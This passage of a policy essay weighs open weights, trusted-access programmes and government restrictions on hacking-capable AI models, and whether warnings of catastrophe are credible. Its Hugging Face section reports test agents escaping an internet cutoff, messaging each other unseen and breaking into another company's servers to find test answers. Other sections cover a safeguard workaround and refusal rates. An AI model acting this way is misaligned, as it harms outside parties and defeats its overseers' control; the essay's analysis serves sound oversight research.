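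On the catastrophic view, tests before release matter most for models that nobody can withdraw, but the framework leaves those models out. The government can still test an open model after release without its developer's help. According to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), CAISI had issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, and found one DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Such reports can warn companies against using a model, but CAISI can download the model only once everyone else can.

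The June order classifies the benchmarks for hacking ability, and this secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for the results. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training for them and attackers from learning from them. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers will not know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. A hospital choosing between two models could learn a good deal from a list of the abilities tested, the pass marks and the results, and an attacker would learn little from it.

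In the voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September, six companies also agreed to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In December they agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to monitor models during training and deployment. But two of the signers, Meta and Nvidia, also publish weights and cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, so auditors have to finish their work on those models before release.

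## Who should hold the most powerful models

Even a perfect test would show only what a model can do. Somebody would still have to decide who gets to use it. People give five main answers: anyone able to run it, many competing firms and states, a few firms that serve vetted users, governments, or nobody for now.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, holds the first view, at least for defence. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published after its agents broke into his company's servers, he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The investor David Sacks is closer to the second view. He sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models can do, and accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

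Anthropic and OpenAI follow the third answer with their best hacking models. The fourth appeals to people who see advanced AI as a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to control the most dangerous models much as they control weapons. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fifth answer in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

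| Who should hold the models | Harm this view fears most | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone able to run them | A few companies or officials decide what everyone else may do with AI | Having the weights gives people comparable power |
| Many competing firms and states | Monopoly, and dependence on one supplier | Rivals will stay careful while they race |
| A few firms serving vetted users | Criminals and hostile states get the best tools | The firms can control their own models and will choose users fairly |
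| Governments | Attacks that threaten a whole country | Officials will use this power only for safety |
| Nobody for now | Loss of control | Every capable country would stop |

Few people give the same answer for every model. Amodei, for example, would let anyone have models without dangerous abilities, while his company restricts its most dangerous ones.

### Concentrated control as the catastrophe

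Fear of catastrophe is usually a reason against publishing model weights, but the risk that a small group could use AI to entrench its power is a reason in favour. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and some dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. If AI systems could do this work, a small group that controlled them would need far fewer willing people. The systems could also watch constantly for opposition, so the group might keep power indefinitely. This would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would have permanently lost its prospects.

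Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk, and so can take catastrophe as seriously as Hendrycks does while reaching the opposite conclusion about who should have powerful AI. The Stimson Center makes a milder version of the argument. It accepts that temporarily restricting Anthropic's Mythos may have been right, but warns that companies with worse intentions could use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers people receive.

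Amodei also fears domination, but by an authoritarian state that builds the most powerful AI first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) therefore argues that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Both sides worry that somebody will gain an unbeatable advantage, but they disagree about whether anyone can safely have one, even an elected government and the companies it supervises.

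Amodei's position is strongest if somebody is bound to win the race, because a winner with courts, elections and a free press is less likely to abuse its power. But those restraints also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as officials who refuse illegal orders. If AI could replace these people, a democracy would lose some of the protection that made it a safer winner.

Publishing weights does little to address either version of this fear. A group that planned to seize power would use its newest model, which it would not have to release or even announce. Open models a few months behind would give everyone else some means of resisting. This could matter if the leader's advantage were small, but not if a few months of progress made the leader unbeatable. Rules on companies' use of unreleased models, and laws on governments' use of AI against their own citizens, would address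 the danger more directly. Open weights could also help a small dictatorship monitor and censor people even if it can't train its own model.

### Owning an AI and renting one

Alexander's reason for valuing open models is more everyday: people can own them instead of renting them on a company's terms.

A company that rents out a model can change or withdraw it, as customers of Fable 5 soon found. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 as a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. If a request seemed to involve distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, Fable passed it to an older model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. On 12 June, it withdrew the model from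 everyone because of the US government's order.

Anthropic had a safety reason for keeping the data. It wanted to study attempts to get around Fable's safeguards and shut down successful attacks. Renting a model is uncomfortable because the company has power over its customers, but that power also lets the company stop a dangerous customer.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

A copy of a model is of little use without a computer that can run it. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of one or more machines. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, each billion weights takes up about half a gigabyte. According to The Stack, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. The table compares them with a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

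| Model | Weights | Minimum memory | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | About 14 GB | A good graphics card in a home computer |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | About 370 GB | Four small AI workstations with 128 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 1,400 GB | A data-centre server with eight of the largest chips |

A server that can hold Kimi K3 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so very few individuals or small businesses could afford one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. A reader asked whether a small firm could do the same with only the Qwen model, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. The arithmetic supports this, but four Sparks would still be a serious expense for a school or a local shop.

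Renting hardware removes much of this barrier. Many cloud companies can host an open model, so a customer that one company turns away can try another, and Moonshot cannot withdraw Kimi K3 from all of them. This makes users much less dependent on the developer. But customers who rent hardware still depend on cloud companies, and a government can give orders to those companies too.

Moonshot also keeps most of its lead, since downloading Kimi K3 does not give others the means to build its successor. Users with more computing power can also get more out of the same weights. A state could run thousands of copies of Kimi K3 for months, while a student could not. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites tests in which AISI let models process ten times as much text during simulated attacks, which improved their performance by up to 59%.

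Open weights spread the use of AI much more evenly than power over it. They can give a hospital privacy or a small company a choice of suppliers, but they are weak protection against domination by whoever has the most computers.

Open-weight models can also create a new kind of dependence. ORF Middle East reports that in April 2026, Chinese models handled more than 45% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, up from under 2% in October 2024. Because open weights can still hide weaknesses, it sees smaller countries as choosing between two kinds of dependence, and advises them to make sure they can switch. Open weights partly help, since no foreign government can remotely shut down a copy on a country's own computers, but the country would still need somebody else to build the next model.

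### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried trusted access on a large scale in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It decided not to offer the model to the public until it had better safeguards, and set up Project Glasswing instead. Some critics doubt Anthropic's warnings.

The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The reasoning was that a flaw fixed in Windows or Chrome protects huge numbers of people who will never have access to Mythos.

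The first group had obvious gaps. IAPS found no sign of Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make the control systems for power grids, water plants and factories. It also could not tell how much help reached the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because Anthropic had not published a full list of participants. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million in credits.

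Foreign institutions had even less reason to feel included. In May, ORF Middle East wrote that it knew of no company outside the United States that had publicly joined. Germany's central bank asked for European access, while the Swiss financial regulator warned that making such models available to everyone without controls would itself be a systemic risk. A bank regulator could reasonably hold both views, since it could want the banks it supervises to have the model without making it available to people who attack them. A minister in Singapore told parliament that the country should not assume it would always get early access.

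The White House blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand the programme to 120 organisations, citing national security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to ORF Middle East. In June, after talks with the government, Anthropic announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they include organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

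If only a few organisations can have a model, it makes sense to start with those whose failure would hurt the most people. A small hospital then has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products, and then for its own staff to install the fixes. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. By that estimate, the roughly 200 members in June were at most about one in a thousand of those who will need them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it had little time to reach the rest.

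Selective access affects competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included one bank and several companies that sell security products, and their rivals had good reason to worry about falling behind. Anthropic can also charge for access. None of this shows that Anthropic chose members for profit, but outsiders cannot check without a full list of members and the reasons for each decision. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such projects.

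On 6 October, Anthropic widened access by expanding its Cyber Verification Program (2026). Security professionals with a paid account can apply through it for one of three levels of access to the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a separate fund of $35 million in credits for open-source projects, starting with a small number of larger grants.

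### Levels of trust at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began with a wider range of users and varied how much each could do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the three levels that existed in May:

- Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders got a version that refused less often, for work such as studying malware and checking that a patch works.
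- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could carry out practice attacks on systems they had permission to test.

Individuals who wanted the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing. A criminal who stole a trusted user's password would get that user's privileges. OpenAI still blocked some requests from verified defenders, such as requests to steal credentials or attack someone else's system.

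In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialised cybersecurity models. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the new partners. On one set of requests typical of defenders, OpenAI found that ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%, the Blue version with 2% and the Red tier's GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95%, so passing the checks for Blue made almost no difference on these requests. The set probably contained mostly high-risk requests, since OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders. TechRadar, which reported the figures in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, could not verify them.

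Many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complained in November that Blue's limits left them worse off than attackers who used open-weight models without safeguards.

OpenAI was even more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra. The public could use the model for most purposes, but only a small group of testers had access to its full hacking abilities in September. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure and belong to the trusted-access programme. OpenAI would not name the companies. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra would help defenders without creating too much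 risk.

OpenAI has a security reason to keep the list secret, since publishing it would tell criminals whose accounts to steal. But OpenAI also sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in who gets access and when. It could let an independent auditor see the list and the reasons for each refusal without publishing them.

A company can widen access quickly once it decides to. By November, OpenAI said that thousands of security professionals were taking part in Daybreak. It then introduced a stronger model, GPT‑6 Cyber, which only a limited number of Red customers could use at first, so each new model restarts the wait for everyone else. In one demonstration, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel for flaws and prepared patches for 948 potential problems, at a cost of $1.2 million. Few defenders could afford such a search even if OpenAI gave them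 access.

### The restriction on foreign access

Companies that host their models can decide who uses them, but a government can overrule them within hours. For example, a Commerce Department order that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

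According to the Stimson Center, Amazon had told senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any workaround. This is Anthropic's account, but outsiders had little other information because the order did not give specific details of the government's concern.

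Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which Sobhan describes as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June, the government lifted the restriction on both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the option of restricting the models again.

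If Fable's safeguards had collapsed, the ability to withdraw it worldwide in one evening would have been very valuable. Nobody could do that with Kimi K3. But the order restricted access by nationality, which was a poor measure of risk. If Anthropic had been able to tell users apart by nationality, the order would have blocked a German bank's security team while letting an American criminal keep using Fable. The order also relied on evidence the public could not examine, and it interrupted a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

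Some European politicians called Washington's power over these models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. The Stimson Center notes that the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which led some people to suspect that officials could also use safety powers to punish a company for disobedience. There is no proof that this happened, but an order without published reasons makes the suspicion hard to dispel. Anthropic itself wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

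Government pressure can also work without a formal order, so company control and government control already overlap in practice. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

### The breach at Hugging Face

Trusted access also assumes that a developer can contain its own model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off many of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to cut the test off from the internet. The agents got online anyway, and between 9 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

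OpenAI had chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. After an outage on 4 July, security staff rebuilt the affected system without realising how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

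Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI had never published the internal model's weights or offered the model to customers, but its agents still attacked another company. Keeping weights private therefore does not contain a model's actions. For anyone who fears loss of control, the incident is strong evidence that the danger can begin inside a leading laboratory, before any decision about release.

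Containment may still be possible despite the incident. OpenAI says the monitoring it already used in other work would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. In a later test, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls made it over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed. Even if they are right, OpenAI left its protections off when it most needed them, during a test of dangerous abilities.

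It is also poor evidence for publishing weights, since anyone could then have run the same model without safeguards.

Hugging Face's investigation of the attack supports the case for open models. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers to analyse. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The staff had to submit real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted-access programme only afterwards.

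Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, on Hugging Face's systems. Trusted access to a hosted model would have solved the refusals, but the data would have had to leave those systems. A company that can afford the hardware therefore has a good reason to keep an open model ready for emergencies, even if it also has trusted access.

Sacks used the incident to argue against limiting American models. He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to fix, though this was a single developer's claim. Hugging Face was more careful, even though it profits from open models. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to prepare a model they could run themselves. One well-equipped company's success shows that an open model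 can be valuable in defence, but not how many attackers the same model helps. It is also weak evidence about biological weapons, where recovery is far harder.

### Keeping a model from everyone

After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and for now not even its own researchers can use it. OpenAI could cut off all access because it had never given copies to anyone else. It also delayed some training of newer models while it improved its safeguards.

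OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so one company's restraint only delays wider access to those abilities. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that applies everywhere.

A worldwide halt would deal with loss of control more directly than the other four answers, because it would prevent anyone from building the systems in question. But governments would have to check large data centres, including those of their rivals, and would need some way to respond to a country that cheated. They would have to stop secret military projects as well as commercial ones. If only the more careful countries stopped, the others could end up with the most powerful AI, which is the outcome Amodei fears most.

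## Whether warnings of catastrophe are reliable, self-serving or distracting

Governments are unlikely to agree to a halt, or even to a lasting limit on open weights, unless they believe the people who warn of catastrophe. Critics object that earlier warnings came to nothing, that companies issuing warnings stand to profit, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Each objection would weaken the case for closed models differently. A record of false alarms would suggest that catastrophe is less likely than the warnings imply. A commercial motive would make a company's warnings less credible but would not change the danger. Warnings that distract from present harms could do damage even if they are true.

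### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. These are all mundane harms, so the best-known case of a developer withholding a model as too dangerous did not involve a warning of catastrophe. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

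It then released larger versions in stages, with about 350 million weights in May, 770 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Partners in AI and security received the two largest versions early. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported the main findings in November:

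- Cornell researchers asked people how credible the model's text was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of the next largest.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.
- OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code for it and no actual cases.

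OpenAI treated the small rise in credibility as a reason to publish, which was an early argument from marginal risk. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outside researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019.

The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and a propagandist running a downloaded copy had no reason to discuss it where OpenAI would see. GPT-2 was also not much use to a criminal. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time.

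### What a run of safe releases proves

The next wave of fear came in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 as a hosted model and some people worried about what would happen once open models caught up. Nathan Lambert, who favours open models and writes about them in the newsletter Interconnects AI, recalls in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that these fears were more hypothetical than today's and often concerned biological weapons. Many people also expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Lambert replies that other bottlenecks limited disinformation, and that both waves of fear "came and went".

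He is right that open models passed GPT-4's level without a known catastrophe. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices even from the stronger models of 2025, which suggests that fears of biological misuse were at least premature. People who said that a GPT-4-level open model would be a disaster should lose some credibility as forecasters.

But a safe release is evidence mainly about models of similar ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability runs from level 1 to level 10. There is a 50% chance that every level is safe to publish, and a 5% chance for each level that it is the first dangerous one. If developers publish models at levels 1 to 6 without harm, the chance that every level is safe rises from 50% to 71%, which supports the optimists. Yet the chance that level 7 is the first dangerous one also rises, from 5% to 7%, because fewer levels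 are left where the danger could begin.

The result depends on those starting probabilities. Someone who had expected most of the danger at lower levels of capability would have good reason to worry less. But nobody can infer from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent story, that it is safe to publish a model that can break into a company's network. Evidence from a model as capable as the ones people worry about is much more useful.

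### Mythos and the small open models

Warnings about Claude Mythos Preview had a firmer basis than those about GPT-2 or GPT-4. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model itself, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Lambert also found the danger "far more tangible" than before, because criminals already attack computers and many systems are plainly vulnerable. He thought hacking might be the point at which publishing a text model became morally doubtful, although he opposed any general ban.

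The best-known challenge came from Aisle, the security firm that searches software with a mixture of closed and open models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described how the firm took flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words in which companies price text). A subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. One open model worked it out fully and another partly, while a third labelled the code robust.

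Fort concluded that most of the value lies in the system a security firm builds around a model, not in the model itself. Aisle sells such a system, so the conclusion helps its business, but Fort himself listed most of the test's gaps. The models did not have to search a whole program, which can contain hundreds of thousands of files, and they often received a hint about what to look for. They also had no tools and did not build a working attack.

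After publication, a reader called Chase Brower pointed out a more serious problem, which was that one of the models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Aisle then gave the repaired code to six models, three times each. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs, and three of them were wrong every time. A model that gives the same answer for broken and repaired code has not shown that it can detect the flaw, so the perfect score on the original code is much less impressive than it looks.

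None of the small models came up with Mythos's method of attack either. The code Mythos needed to deliver was more than 1,000 bytes long, but the FreeBSD flaw let in only about 300 at a time, so Mythos split the code across 15 requests. Some of the small models proposed other routes, which Aisle did not test. Anthropic's researchers write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that this part of the work, turning flaws into complete chains of attack, was the ability that concerned them most.

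*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that well-known sceptics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted Aisle's result, but objects that the models got very detailed context. Aisle's Fort replied in a comment under the essay that people should not confuse these "toy experiments" with the firm's record on real software. That record is better evidence: Fort says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that after Anthropic had finished with FreeBSD, Aisle found three more flaws there, which FreeBSD's developers confirmed. This shows that experts with a good system can compete with Mythos at finding flaws, but not that a small model can do it alone.

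Aisle's result can also be used to argue both for and against open release. If small open models could already do most of what made Mythos dangerous, withholding Mythos achieved less than Anthropic hoped, but the open models were more dangerous than their defenders had believed.

### An open model of the same class

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published on 28 August 2026, provided a much better test of the warnings. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic had the model attack known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic also gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, which it combined into a working attack in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention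 and cost $20.40. Anthropic has an interest in making open rivals look dangerous, but it gains nothing from saying that one of them nearly matches its own model.

GLM-5.3 came sooner and was smaller than Lambert had expected in April. He thought open developers took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed laboratories could do, but GLM-5.3's weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. He also guessed that a model like Mythos might need about 100 leading AI chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which would keep it away from most attackers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At half a byte each, they take up about 160 GB. GLM-5.2 can run on four small workstations, and GLM-5.3 would fit on two of them. Lambert had warned that his figures were rough, but hardware offers less protection than he suggested.

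It is harder to establish what the attackers did with GLM-5.3. In early October, more than a month after its release, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open in April. A burst of serious flaws then came to light, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which cited two warnings he considered exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, and Anthropic had said that the effects of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software.

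The burst does not prove either side right. Defenders have often found newly disclosed flaws and are fixing them, so disclosures can rise when security improves as well as when attacks increase. Hosted models also find many flaws. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped find 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Showing how much GLM-5.3 contributed would require evidence from actual break-ins, but an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai.

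Another weakness in Lambert's claim about April is that selected defenders had already been using Mythos for nearly five months to find and fix flaws when GLM-5.3 became public. If little went wrong in September, one reason may be that Anthropic had withheld Mythos in April. The GLM-5.3 release is therefore decent evidence that an open release need not bring immediate disaster when defenders have had a head start. It is weak evidence that the head start was unnecessary, and it has no bearing on biological weapons.

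### Who gains from a warning

People have accused AI developers of exaggerating danger for their own benefit since GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, found that many language researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the model only for media attention. Packt Hub collected similar complaints from the time. In one, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because it inflated the model's reputation and stopped others from checking the work.

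The modern accusation is that AI companies warn of catastrophe to limit competition. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack that AI had carried out without much human help. When a US senator expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its own regulator, but LeCun meant that companies with closed models were frightening politicians into regulating open models out of existence. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one limits what the paid one's owner can charge, so a ban on the free one would be worth a lot of money to that owner.

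Defenders of openness have commercial interests too. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suspects that business interests explain much of the support for the July open letter. The reasons given below for Nvidia, Replit and OpenAI come from her account.

| Company | Position | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns about open models with strong hacking abilities | Less competition for its hosted models |
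| Meta, when LeCun worked there | Opposed restrictions on open models | Freedom to keep publishing its own |
| Nvidia | Signed the letter | More customers for the chips that run open models, as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less |
| Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models | Signed the letter | Lower prices and models it can adapt |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, though its best models are closed | Less government control over what it may release |
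| Aisle | Says small models can do much of the work | Customers for a system that uses them |

Anthropic's proposals only partly fit the charge that such warnings are self-serving. Amodei calls a ban on open models protectionist and opposes it, but he wants limits on chip exports to China, measures against companies that train models on American ones, and stricter safety tests for all models. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the tests would be hardest on open developers, who cannot fix a model after release. But Anthropic would have to pass the tests too, so they are not just a way to burden its rivals, and they could make people safer even if Anthropic profits from them.

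### Did the warnings backfire?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its warnings seem to have hurt it badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* argues that no company has had its own warnings turned against it so brutally. Its timeline runs from Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI, through the decision to withhold Mythos and a 5 June call for leading laboratories to slow down together, to the government order a week later that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

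That sequence does not show that the warnings caused the order. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary the day before the order to complain about the models' safeguards. Officials also felt that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously, which a source close to the company disputed. Some weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The warnings probably contributed, though. Axios notes that Anthropic had alarmed both the administration and the public about its model's hacking abilities, and an official who had heard for months that Mythos was dangerous had less reason to dismiss Amazon's report.

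Even if the warnings did cause the restriction, that would be little evidence of why Anthropic issued them, because a company can exaggerate a danger to impress customers and the government may then believe it. The Next Web's criticism of Anthropic's motives is also inconsistent about the order of events. It says the company released Fable four days before filing to sell shares to the public, but its own timeline puts the filing eight days before the release.

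A developer's motives affect how strongly its unsupported warning counts as evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If its developer would issue a warning either way, for the publicity, the warning leaves the chance at 20%. If the developer would issue warnings for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, a warning raises the chance to only 27%. A flag from an outside test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would raise it to 69%. These invented figures show why it is reasonable to discount claims by a company with a stake in the matter, but not results that other people have checked.

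The British government's tests of Mythos matter more than anything Anthropic said about itself. Lambert reports that the research institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through Firefox, and Anthropic describes a very similar attack on a browser it does not name. Claims in favour of openness should also be judged on the evidence. A hospital can keep its records private by running a model itself, even if Nvidia profits from openness.

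### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The distraction objection could hold even if every warning were sincere. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which quotes the editorial and disputes it, notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered catastrophic risks less likely and said they could not be ruled out, but warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as child abuse material and disinformation. The article adds that when wealthy countries dwell on extinction, they can overlook people in poorer countries whom AI is already harming.

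An essay in The Wire Science combines this objection with the charge of self-interest, arguing that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from AI companies than dealing with the harm they are already doing. This would be a good explanation for vague talk of extinction, but it is less convincing when a company asks for compulsory tests of its own products.

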